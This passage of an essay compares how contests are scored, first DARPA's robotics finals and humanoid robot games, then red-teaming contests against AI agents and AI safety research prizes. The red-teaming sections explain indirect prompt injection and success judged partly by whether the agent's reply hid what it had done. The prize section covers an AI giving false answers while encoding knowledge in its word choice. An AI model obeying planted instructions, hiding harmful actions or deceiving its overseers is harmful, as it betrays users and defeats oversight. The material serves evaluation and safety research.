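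The evidence for that conclusion is limited because the replies were voluntary, teams judged their own failures, and the study doesn't count how many failures each cause produced. The researchers also had a robot whose record supported their advice. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that WPI-CMU was the only team to attempt every task on both days without a fall or any physical help.

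WPI-CMU's robot took four seconds per step, although it could walk reliably at 0.8 seconds per step. Its software estimated the forces on its body and froze it when it was about to topple, which prevented two falls in the finals. In one case, a forearm failed during cutting, and the drill wedged in the wall and pushed the robot backward. The robot froze, and the operator recovered it.

The team's robot never fell and scored 14 points out of 16 over the two days, but the team finished outside the top three. IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day and still came second, because only each team's better run counted. A rescue service might reasonably prefer the first team's robot to IHMC's.

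### Whether the challenge was a failure

A month after the finals, Erik Sofge of Popular Science called the challenge a bust. The winning run took nearly 45 minutes, and he thought his kindergarten-age daughter could have finished in ten. He compared the finals with DARPA's 2012 announcement, which said robots would climb into a vehicle, scale a ladder, connect a hose and break through a concrete wall. In the finals, the teams put the robots in the vehicles, stairs replaced the ladder, a plug held in place by magnets replaced the hose, and the hole in the wall was only big enough for a cat. Pratt had said that fallen robots would have to get up by themselves, but DARPA settled for the ten-minute penalty, and only CHIMP got up unaided.

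Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant who watched the finals, compared them with the trials instead, in an article that Robohub republished. In the trials eighteen months earlier, the robots had needed safety lines and far more remote control. In the finals, they worked without safety lines and over a poor data link, and the total time for eight tasks had fallen from as much as four hours to one.

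Both descriptions are accurate, since Sofge measured the robots against what DARPA had first promised and Templeton measured them against what they could do before. But nobody can say how large the improvement was, because DARPA changed the tasks as well as the conditions. For example, DARPA meant the debris to make robots use their arms, but it was so light that heavy robots on wheels pushed through it. The winning team had prepared for the harder version and complained that this one was too easy.

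As a remedy, Sofge proposed another contest in which every robot has to fall. It's a good idea, because a contest doesn't show whether a robot could get up if it never happens to fall. KAIST, for example, won without any plan for getting up.

Disaster work is still difficult for humanoid robots. In August 2026, 23 robots attempted a firefighting exercise at a Beijing fire station (Sun, 2026, *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*). They had 30 minutes to identify hazardous materials, close three valves and use a fire extinguisher. Three robots finished, according to eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills*.

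### What one good run proves

Suppose a robot has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of eight tasks. Its chance of completing all eight is 0.8^8, or about 17%. If 24 such robots enter, the chance that at least one completes the course is 1 − (1 − 0.168)^24, or about 99%. A robot that does so will look far better than those that fail, though it is no better, and its chance of repeating the performance is still about 17%.

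The same calculation for other levels of reliability shows how little a full score reveals:

| Success rate per task | One robot completes all eight | At least one of 24 does | One robot does it twice in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 33% | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 6% | 76% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 17% | 99% | 3% |
| 90% | 43% | Over 99.9% | 19% |
| 99% | 92% | Over 99.9% | 85% |

When robots succeed at 80% or more of their tasks, a crowd is almost sure to see a full score and can't tell from it whether the robots fail at one task in five or one in a hundred.

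The calculation assumes that success at one task doesn't affect the next, that all the robots are equally good, and that each gets one try at each task. None of this was quite true in Pomona. MIT's robot did worse on the second day because of damage from the first, so its failures were clustered. Clustering makes full scores more common for a given success rate. In the extreme case, where a single cause decides all eight tasks, a robot with an 80% success rate would complete the course 80% of the time. A problem that hit every team at once, such as bad weather, would make it less likely that any team finished.

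The teams also differed in skill, since some robots never reached the door. A win is therefore some evidence that a robot is among the better ones, but weak evidence of how reliable it is. Robots in Pomona earned three full scores in at most 48 runs. Equally skilled robots that succeeded at each task 71% of the time would produce about the same number. CHIMP had the only full score of the first day and crashed its car on the second, so no robot earned full scores on both days.

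Extra tries also change what success means. One robot that finished the Beijing exercise needed a second try to line up with the extinguisher, and its engineers had allowed it up to three. If each try works 80% of the time, independently of the others, allowing three tries raises the chance of success at a task to 99.2%, and the chance of completing eight tasks to 94%. Retrying is useful in a real fire if there is time and a failed try does no damage. But the organiser should report the number of tries, because a robot that needs three is slower and riskier than one that succeeds on the first.

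The best remedy is repetition. Over ten runs, the 80% robot would complete the course about twice and the 99% robot about nine times, a difference anyone can see. If ten full runs would take too long, an organiser can repeat single tasks and keep one full run for the audience.

Repeating a test at one site still doesn't show how results differ between sites. Dasari and colleagues argue in a 2022 paper, quoted in Norton's *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (2025), that absolute scores on a benchmark task are meaningless because nobody can reproduce a robot set-up precisely. In Pomona, the WPI-CMU team had to change settings that had been stable on its own copy of the course.

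### Scoring human help

Organisers who want to reward autonomy can run separate classes, adjust the score, or count each time a person helps. Robot contests in 2025 and 2026 have tried all three.

Separate classes are the simplest way to handle different levels of autonomy, because nobody has to decide how much credit autonomy deserves. *Beijing to host robotics competition in October* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes six categories, with remote-controlled and autonomous robots competing separately within each of three body types. But dividing the teams this way can leave few in each category. When the article was written, 24 teams had registered, an average of four per category. A robot that works alone most of the time but needs occasional help also fits neither class well.

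Adjusting the score keeps everyone in one ranking, but the organiser's choice of number can decide the winner. At the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games, the organisers multiplied autonomous runners' times by 0.8. The Robot Report describes a 100-metre final in which an autonomous robot crossed the line third and won. Quadruped Robot Challenges' *IROS 2026 Legged Robot Challenges* uses a much larger adjustment, giving four times as many points for crossing a test lane without any contact with the operator's controls, on the grounds that autonomy is often slower.

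A penalty can also affect how a team behaves after its first mistake. According to *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026), any human intervention in the household event of the 2026 humanoid games turned the whole run into a remote-controlled one, worth half the points. A robot that did 300 points' worth of chores with one nudge would get 150 and lose to a robot that did 160 points' worth alone. After helping its robot once, a team has no reason to avoid helping again, so it might as well steer the robot through the remaining chores.

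Counting each intervention avoids that problem. The Humanoid IKEA Assembly Challenge, also held in 2026, banned remote control but let people assist, with a deduction for every touch, so teams had a reason to minimize help throughout. This measure is crude, though, because a slight push and a complete repositioning carried the same deduction.

The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a $10 million contest that ended in 2022, sought a robot through which a person could act at a distance. Judges therefore operated the robots after brief training, so teams could not win by using their own experts. In DARPA's finals, the operators had practised for months. NimbRo, which had used nine operators in 2015, won the XPRIZE with a system that a newcomer could use. Organisers who want to compare human-controlled machines should supply the operators rather than let teams use their own.

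NIST is planning a new test for humanoids that is a benchmark, not a contest. NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* proposes a small set of movement and handling tasks that any commercial humanoid should manage. Manufacturers may run the tests themselves or send their robots to a test site, and NIST will publish combined results. The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) quotes Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM, who says that marketing videos have filled the gap because there is no agreed measure.

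Combined results may persuade more companies to take part, but buyers can't use them to choose a robot. They could also look too good if only manufacturers with strong robots volunteer. NIST has not yet said how it would treat remote control. A separate contest at a humanoid robotics conference in California, scheduled for 6–9 December 2026, will reward autonomy but still give points for remote-controlled work, according to Humanoid Guide's *IEEE Humanoids 2026 puts factory labor at center of agenda* (2026).

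Organisers should log what the human operators did and what the system did on its own, whichever scoring rule they use. A reader who thinks autonomy is worth twice as much, or nothing, can then recalculate the ranking. DARPA was well placed to keep such a log because the operators' commands passed through its own network, but Atkeson and colleagues had to ask the teams for this information afterward.

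### Reporting an AI contest

AI contests have the same problems, but they are harder to see. Many AI systems generate text partly at random, so the same system can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. A person can also help a system by adding a hint, restarting it when it gets stuck, or picking the best of five answers, and none of this shows in the final answer.

Suppose an organiser hides eight pieces of sabotage in a large program and invites teams to enter AI systems that search for them. Each system runs 20 times. Two invented entries might produce these results:

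| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 8 found | 7 found |
| Average run | 5.1 found | 6.6 found |
| Worst run | 1 found | 6 found |
| Human messages per run | 12 | None |
| Time and tools per run | 10 hours, with web access | 1 hour, without web access |
| Most common reason for a miss | Stopped before reading every file | Read the sabotage and judged it harmless |

If the best run decides the contest, as it did in Pomona, A wins. A company that planned to check each new version of its software once should choose B. A company that could run A 20 times and combine the findings might still prefer A, if it also had someone to write the messages.

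The results should report each entry's time and tools, because AI scores can change a great deal with the test set-up. To show whether a full score came from a better system or from extra time, the organiser can either give every entry the same allowance or test each one under several. For tools that people are meant to use, such as an assistant for human auditors, the organiser can follow the XPRIZE and have the same group of auditors try every entry after equal training.

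The reasons for failure matter most for safety. A's usual failure might disappear with a longer time limit. B's is more worrying, because an attacker could learn what kind of sabotage B labels harmless and write more of it. A ranking doesn't show this difference, just as the videos of falling robots didn't show the operators' errors.

Finding the reasons for a result is easier with software than with robots, because the organiser can save every step an entry takes. Before the contest, the organiser should list the possible causes, including its own faults, such as a server crash, so that it can repeat the runs they affect. In Pomona, the six minutes WPI-CMU lost stayed in its official time. People from outside the teams should decide which cause applies to each result.

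## Running a red-teaming contest

DARPA could test a vehicle on a course its own staff had laid out. But an organiser who wants to know how easily people can make an AI model break its safety rules has to rely on whoever enters. The result therefore depends partly on who the entrants are, what earns them money and what counts as a success.

### From DEF CON to AI agents

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, sat at laptops and tried to make chatbots from several AI companies misbehave. Later contests had stricter scoring. In a 2024 contest at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning, some teams defended chatbots that each held a secret, and others tried to extract the secrets. According to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), the organisers accepted only 44 of 72 defences after testing whether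 the chatbots were still useful, and attackers ranked higher if they needed fewer attempts. Microsoft then offered $10,000 for attacks on an email assistant and gave more points for harder levels. *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) counts 621 participants and 370,724 submissions.

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run the largest contests since then. Their targets are AI agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by looking up medical records or editing code. Many of the attacks are *indirect prompt injections*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent reads while working for someone else. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first of two large contests, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt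 Injections?*, describe the second:

| | AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March–April 2025 | Reported March 2026 |
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Route of attack | Direct chat or hidden instructions | Hidden instructions only |
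| What counted as success | The agent broke its rules | Usually, the agent did something harmful and its reply did not reveal this |

More contests followed in 2026. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, reports on the second edition of a multilingual challenge focused on Asia-Pacific. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far in October, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI and new scenarios every week until 2 November. A person must operate each agent being tested, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

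### Recruiting and paying the attackers

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the rules for the 2025 contest, divided the prize money among several kinds of work:

- $86,000 for the people with the most successes
- $45,000 shared among successful attacks, so that people far down the ranking could still earn something
- $25,800 in bonuses of $300 for the first person to break every scenario in a weekly batch on a given model
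- $10,000 for finding harmless requests that a model wrongly refused
- $5,000 for the first 50 newcomers to succeed

The prize for wrong refusals helps expose models that look safe only because they refuse too much. Because the prizes were split, the fourth-ranked entrant earned more than anyone else in the top ten, with a total of $9,262.

An entrant could earn credit only once for each scenario on each model. Without that rule, the easiest way to win would have been to repeat one successful attack on the weakest model. But the rule also capped the score. Gray Swan (2025) reports that the top five entrants each had exactly 924 successes and were ranked by speed. They had probably earned every available credit. A developer would have liked them to look for a second way into each model, but the main ranking gave them no reason to. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* describes a small contest linked to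 DEF CON in 2025 that instead offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that a panel found most interesting. Such prizes reward new ideas, but the result is less objective.

A large number of entrants doesn't guarantee a broad test. In the 2026 report by Dziemian and colleagues, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% each of attempts, submissions and successes. A different 50 might have produced quite different results, and an organiser can lose several of its best people to a rival contest.

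Skilled attackers are also getting harder to find. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the best performer in the original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than tricking chatbots, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, much as robotics contests have junior leagues.

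The wording of the instructions can also affect how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five real instruction sheets, including one from the 2025 challenge, into 45 versions. They gave each version to the same AI attacker and ran 22,500 attacks against five models. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successes than descriptions in between. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm. People may react to wording differently from an AI attacker, but publishing the instructions takes little effort, and Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret the results without them.

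### Guarding the count

The organisers of the 2026 contest wanted to compare models, so they had to keep entrants from all attacking the same one. They gave each model a different false name for each entrant and listed the models alphabetically by those names. The first in the list was the default, which made the default effectively random. This stopped entrants from concentrating on a famous company's model or telling one another which false name was easiest to beat. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. But entrants could switch models whenever they liked, and the number of attempts ranged widely, with about 19,600 against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. An experienced entrant may also recognise a model from its style. The 2025 rules threatened to disqualify anyone who tried to identify one.

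In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two automatic judges to count as a success. A program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, so an entrant got no credit if the agent only claimed to have done so. A language model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether the reply revealed the manipulation. The judging model did not receive the text the entrant had planted, so the entrant could not give it instructions directly.

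Judges still make mistakes, and a few mistakes distort the results most for the models that best resist attacks. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, or about 60 times. If judges had wrongly accepted 30 of those, the measured rate would be double the true one. Thirty mistakes would be less than 2% of the roughly 1,670 successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers chose the judging model's pass mark from experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on this one.

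The 2025 contest let entrants appeal to human judges at the UK's AI Security Institute. Appeals correct only one kind of error, because entrants will challenge a wrongly rejected attack but have no reason to report a wrongly accepted one. Gray Swan later applied a stricter judge when selecting attacks from the contest for a benchmark. It would be fairer to have people review a random sample of both accepted and rejected attacks, and for the organiser to publish the rate of judging errors for each model.

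Dziemian and colleagues also removed duplicates, so nobody could inflate the results by resubmitting the same text to the same model and scenario. Their method caught only exact copies, so changing one character was enough to avoid it. The largest group of near-copies contained 63 successes, all from one person, across 21 scenarios and 9 models. This group is useful evidence that one weakness is widespread, but it is closer to a single discovery than to dozens of separate ones.

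Each attack also got only one trial. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successes, many failed even against the model they had beaten. Gray Swan had set a stricter rule in a 2025 contest, requiring an attack to succeed in every one of several test cases. It reports that about 7% of submissions passed. That rule excludes lucky successes, but it also excludes some real weaknesses, because an attacker who can try ten times needs to succeed only once.

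The organisers released the scenarios in waves. They used four in a pilot, which they left out of the results, and another 37 in two main waves. Waves give latecomers something new to attack and prevent the first person with a good method from quickly completing every scenario. But attackers learn as they go, so a model that joins late faces more practised opponents. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took part only in the second wave. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 also joined late, and the organisers warned that this might have inflated attackers' success rate against it.

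### Who receives the attacks

A red-teaming contest produces working attacks, which could help criminals as well as developers. After the 2026 contest, each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on models whose weights are public. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, received everything. The public got the test software and 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen but not on any closed model. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted entrants sign non-disclosure agreements.

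Earlier contests were more open. The SaTML organisers published every chat, and *LLMail-Inject* (2025) accompanied a public dataset of submissions from Microsoft's contest. The targets in these contests were a made-up secret and a simulated email assistant, so publishing the material carried less risk.

Restricting the data gives developers time to fix their models, but it also stops outsiders from rechecking the judging. That matters because some of the companies under test were involved in the contest. Anthropic, whose models came out best, proposed the contest and made suggestions about its design and the writing of the report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had staff among the report's authors. Nothing suggests that this distorted the ranking, and Grok 4, from a company with no authors on the report, also resisted attacks well. Still, the ranking would be easier to trust if a body with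 no model in the contest rejudged a sample of attacks and published the results. CAISI could do this, since it has the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes plans to use the data to improve CAISI's own tests and to advise on future contests.

In 2025, the laboratories that sponsored the contest received the full set of attacks. At the laboratories' request, the published results left seven of the 22 models unnamed. Anonymity helps organizers recruit companies, which have less to lose by entering if they can hide a bad result, but customers can't avoid a weak model if they don't know its name.

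### Choosing what to divide by

The attack success rate depends on what the organiser decides to count as an attempt. In the 2026 contest, an entrant could try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Entrants made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions.

Both figures are correct, and both depend on how the entrants behaved. Someone experimenting with small variations adds many attempts and few successes, which lowers the first rate. If another 200 casual visitors had each made 500 unsuccessful attempts, that rate would have fallen from 3.2% to 2.3% without any change in the models. The second rate depends on how selectively entrants submitted their attempts. If they had submitted every attempt, it would also have been 3.2%.

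A third measure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The share of scenarios is more useful to a company deciding which tasks to trust the model with, because an attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because entrants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to target. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates also average over beginners and failed experiments, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do much better than 3.2%.

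Published figures for the 2025 contest give two success rates that differ by a factor of almost four. Gray Swan's totals imply that attacks succeeded in 3.4% of chats. A table in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average success rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for hidden instructions. The rates were most likely counted or averaged differently, so quoting one without its denominator could easily mislead people.

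### Why the rates do not show a trend

The overall rate fell from 3.4% in the first contest to 3.2% in the second, and the rate for hidden instructions fell from 27.1% to 3.2%. Neither comparison shows how much agents improved, because the second contest had different models, scenarios, entrants and prizes, and its attackers usually had to keep the agent's reply from giving them away as well as make it misbehave.

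*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons make sense only if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. The paper gives an example from medicine, where nobody would judge a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. Adding more attempts would not make the two contests comparable, just as adding more patients would not make the drug comparison fair.

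The number of tries a contest allows can change how secure a model appears. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), AI attackers made up to 15 tries in each of 945 battles against three models. They succeeded on the first try in 0%, 0% and 1% of battles against the three models. Within 15 tries, they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of the same battles.

Jain and colleagues also ran a contest in spring 2026 in which entrants submitted attacking and defending programs, all built around the same model. Attack success rates still differed by 26.5 percentage points between defending programs, so a rate describes the whole program, including the software around the model. In 838 of the 18,422 battles, the defender's software failed for technical reasons. The organisers excluded these battles and got an attack success rate of 19.6%. Counting them as wins for the attacker would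 have given 23.2%.

To measure a trend, an organiser can rerun the same attacks on newer models. Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, since 344 of the attacks had already succeeded against it. But even if all 344 worked again, the others succeeded about 37% of the time on the older model, so the newer model did resist these attacks better. This result doesn't show whether the newer model would resist attackers who had practised on it.

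### What finding nothing would show

Contestants broke every model in both of Gray Swan's contests. As models improve, an organiser will eventually have to report that one model went unbroken.

For ordinary failures, if a system passes *n* random, independent trials without failing, its failure rate is probably no more than about 3/*n*. This bound comes from setting the chance of no failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% and solving for *p*, the probability of failure on each trial. For example, if a driverless car covers 300 miles without a breakdown, and each mile is like any other, its true rate is probably no more than one breakdown per 100 miles. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and notes that 299 clean trials are enough to bound the rate at 1%. By the same rule, 12,000 clean attempts would put the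 failure rate below one in 4,000.

That last figure would mean little in a red-teaming contest. Attackers search for weak points instead of trying things at random. Their attempts aren't independent, especially when 50 people make most of them, and later attackers can build on what earlier ones learned.

An experiment by Jain and colleagues shows how wrong the rule can be. In three scenarios, an AI attacker with no memory of its earlier tries won none of 36 battles. By the rule, its success rate should be below about 8%. An attacker that differed only in remembering its earlier tries won 13 of 36, or 36%, with the same number of tries against the same defenders.

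A clean result can still be good evidence of safety if an acceptable model is much more likely than an unsafe one to produce it. In one of Kaur's examples, a test finds a fault in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so an acceptable model is nine times as likely to pass (90% against 10%). If the test instead finds a fault in 85% of acceptable models, an acceptable model is only 1.5 times as likely to pass (15% against 10%). To estimate these rates, an organiser could secretly enter some models with known weaknesses. If entrants break those quickly but fail to break another model under the same conditions, that is some evidence that the other model is safer.

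Another approach is to report how much effort the attackers spent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers got such help from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not get it from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Casual attempts can lower the percentage of attacks that succeed, but they don't change the price of a successful one. If testers fail to break a model, readers can interpret that result as long as the testers also publish how much they spent.

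### Ranking models and finding faults

Defenders of red-teaming contests can reply that a contest can show which models are easier to break and give developers faults to fix, even if it doesn't measure absolute safety. CAISI values contests for both reasons. The 2026 results support the claim that contests show which models are easier to break fairly well. The order of the models stayed largely the same throughout the contest, attacks did not clearly succeed more often on models with more attackers, and rerunning the same attacks on every model gave a broadly similar order. Attacks that had beaten the strongest model worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

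But a single ranking can hide large differences between tasks. Jain and colleagues ran 60 battles per model in each of two scenarios and counted the attackers' wins:

| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a secret | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Resisting a false claim of authority | 0 | 1 | 26 |

Claude was the weakest of the three models in one scenario and the strongest in the other. A company whose agent handles passwords should choose a different model from one whose agent reviews documents from strangers. Jain and colleagues picked these scenarios because the first results had shown a large gap, so the scenarios are extreme cases, but the differences appeared again when the researchers repeated the test.

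The claim about finding faults is stronger, because one working attack is enough to prove a weakness. Using several attackers helps. Jain and colleagues found that three AI attackers together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best one alone, although they made three times as many attempts. Nobody knows how many weaknesses remain, however. In the 2026 contest, attackers kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate. Organisers could make the benefit easier to judge by asking developers, some months later, how many of the reported attacks still work.

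### Bug bounties

AI companies also pay for reports of flaws outside contests, through standing offers called bug bounties that pay more for more serious flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward for an exceptional critical flaw to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). That is about as much as the whole prize fund of the 2025 challenge. *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* (Hale, 2026) links the increase to growing worries about AI attacks. These bounties mainly cover security flaws, such as a way into other people's accounts, and only some of those flaws involve a model breaking its safety rules. In 2025 Anthropic made an offer closer to a red-teaming contest, with up to $25,000 for a method that would defeat one of its safeguards across many forbidden questions.

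Bounties avoid some problems with contests. If a company pays only for new flaws, nobody earns more by submitting 60 versions of one attack. A bounty can also run from the day a product is released, and it covers the version that customers use. The organisers of the 2026 contest, by contrast, asked companies to switch off the extra filters they normally place around their models, because they wanted to test the models themselves.

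Bounty results can't be used to rank companies, because each company sets its own rules, decides which reports deserve payment and chooses what to publish. Nobody counts the failed attempts, so there is no success rate, and a month with few reports could mean that the product is strong or that the researchers were busy elsewhere. In a contest, many people test the same models at the same time, and outside judges can decide what counts. OpenAI plans to combine the two in late 2026 by running a short security sprint for outside researchers alongside its permanent bounty. A developer could use a contest to compare models before choosing one, and then keep a bounty open for as long as people use the product.

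## Judging prizes for research ideas

In most red-teaming contests, a program can check whether an attack worked. Nobody can write such a program for an essay on how to make future AI systems honest, so a prize for research ideas needs a panel of judges. The panel usually has to choose before anyone has tried the ideas.

Three AI safety prizes show how this has gone:

| | AI Alignment Prize (2017–18) | Eliciting latent knowledge (2022) | Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) |
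|---|---|---|---|
| What people entered | Articles | Training methods | Sets of test questions |
| Entries | Over 40 in the first round, 10 in the last | 197 | 99 |
| Largest award | $7,500 in the last round | $20,000, out of a possible $50,000 | $5,000, out of a possible $100,000 |
| Total paid | $15,000 in the first round, $20,000 in the last | $274,000 | $55,000 |

A panel can also change the number of awards after seeing the entries. The ARC Prize, a contest in AI reasoning, has one track scored by a hidden test and another for papers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the judges added five runners-up to the paper track because the 90 papers were so good. The Inverse Scaling panel, by contrast, did not award most of its prize money.

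### An open call for articles

The AI Alignment Prize was for good work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. *From Announcement: AI alignment prize winners and next round* reports that Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano were so pleased with the first round that they tripled the planned $5,000 and divided the money among six winners. Interest then fell, with 12 participants in the third round and 10 entries in the fourth, after which Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize.

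In the discussion under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement: AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019), one organiser's explanation was that the novelty had worn off and the prize carried too little money and prestige. (Medals also drew more entrants than cash did at the English agricultural shows.) Some readers said they had stopped entering because the winners were mostly established people who would have done the work anyway. One could not find a winner among the 16 awards who had a full-time project in another field. A third-round winner disagreed, having developed the winning idea in spare hours while studying and doing research on molecule design.

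There is better evidence that the prize changed what one person published. Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 in the third round for an essay setting out a mathematical research agenda. Kosoy, who usually avoided publishing anything without substantial theorems, said the essay would probably not have existed without the prize, or would have come much later. In 2023 the research group ALTER offered $50,000 for the best contribution to the same agenda, with a possible job for the winner.

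### Arguing with the judges

The Alignment Research Center, then a two-person organisation, asked a much narrower question. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating the doors, traps and sensors, while the owners watch through a camera. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the AI has worked out that this happened, the owners want it to tell them.

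The owners can train the AI to answer questions by rewarding correct answers, but only when they know the correct answer themselves. In those cases, an AI that reports what happened to the diamond earns the same reward as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera footage misleads everyone, which is when the owners most need the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of finding a training method that produces the first kind of AI.

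The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set up the contest as an argument:

1. An entrant described a training method precisely enough for the judges to see how to carry it out.
2. The judges looked for a counterexample, meaning a possible situation in which the method would produce an AI that gave false answers despite having the right information.
3. The center had already published a list of unfavourable conditions that a method had to survive. For example, honest answers might take far more computation than imitating a human.
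4. If the judges needed a new counterexample to defeat the method, the entrant won at least $5,000. An idea that was new to them and looked promising, or that took a new idea to defeat, could win $50,000.
5. The judges could publish a new counterexample during the contest, and later entries then had to deal with it too.

Many entrants suggested rewarding the AI when its answers helped a second AI, for example to predict what would happen next. The truth about the vault should help more with this than a human's mistaken belief. The judges replied that the first AI could give false answers and encode the useful information in its choice of words. They thought this would almost always be possible, so these entries received only honourable mentions of $1,000.

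Some entrants had blocked the trick by allowing only a few possible answers and checking that the answers were consistent with one another. To counter these entries, the judges had to imagine an AI that hid its code in claims nobody could check, such as claims about events on the far side of the moon. They considered this a substantial extra assumption, so they awarded these entries full prizes. Whether an entry won $1,000 or at least $5,000 therefore depended on how plausible the judges found their own objection.

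This format rewarded people for understanding the problem and finding an argument that the judges had not yet answered. Entrants did not have to solve the whole problem or run an experiment. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, adds that the format gives quick feedback, in a field with little of it, because one imagined failure is enough to reject an idea.

But an experiment would not have helped them much either. A known counterexample could still rule out a method that worked on every AI system in use, although the center said the situations in such counterexamples might never come up in practice. Winning also didn't show that a method worked, only that the judges had needed a new argument against it.

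The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. It was surprised by the quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered. It admitted that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct mistakes. One entrant argued that the judges' counterexample did not apply. A judge admitted misremembering the entrant's proposal, raised a different objection and asked for more detail.

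The judges also had ties to some entrants. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* says that Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he could not receive a prize because he sat on the center's board.

None of the entries solved the problem. Mark Xu, one of the Alignment Research Center's two researchers, wrote after the contest that a complete solution was still plausible and put the chance at perhaps a third. A different open problem later became central to the organization's approach: how to reason formally from the assumption that quantities are independent until there is evidence that they are related.

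### Prizes for tests

The Inverse Scaling Prize left less to the panel's judgment. Larger language models do better than smaller ones at most tasks. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered $100,000 for an important task on which larger models do worse, and another $150,000 in smaller prizes. Such a task might reveal a fault in training that would become more serious as models grew.

Entrants to the contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) submitted at least 300 questions with answers, along with results from several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case an entry depended on a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of the winning questions. Without that check, someone could have entered an easy true-or-false quiz with the answers swapped, on which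 better models would score worse. After these tests, the panel still had to judge how important and surprising each task was.

In one winning task, a model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder". Another winning task used questions such as what a beagle is *not*, and many larger models answered as if the "not" were missing.

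The panel gave eleven third prizes of $5,000 and nothing larger, because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would have serious consequences in real use. Results from later models mostly supported its caution. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much computation as the largest in the contest:

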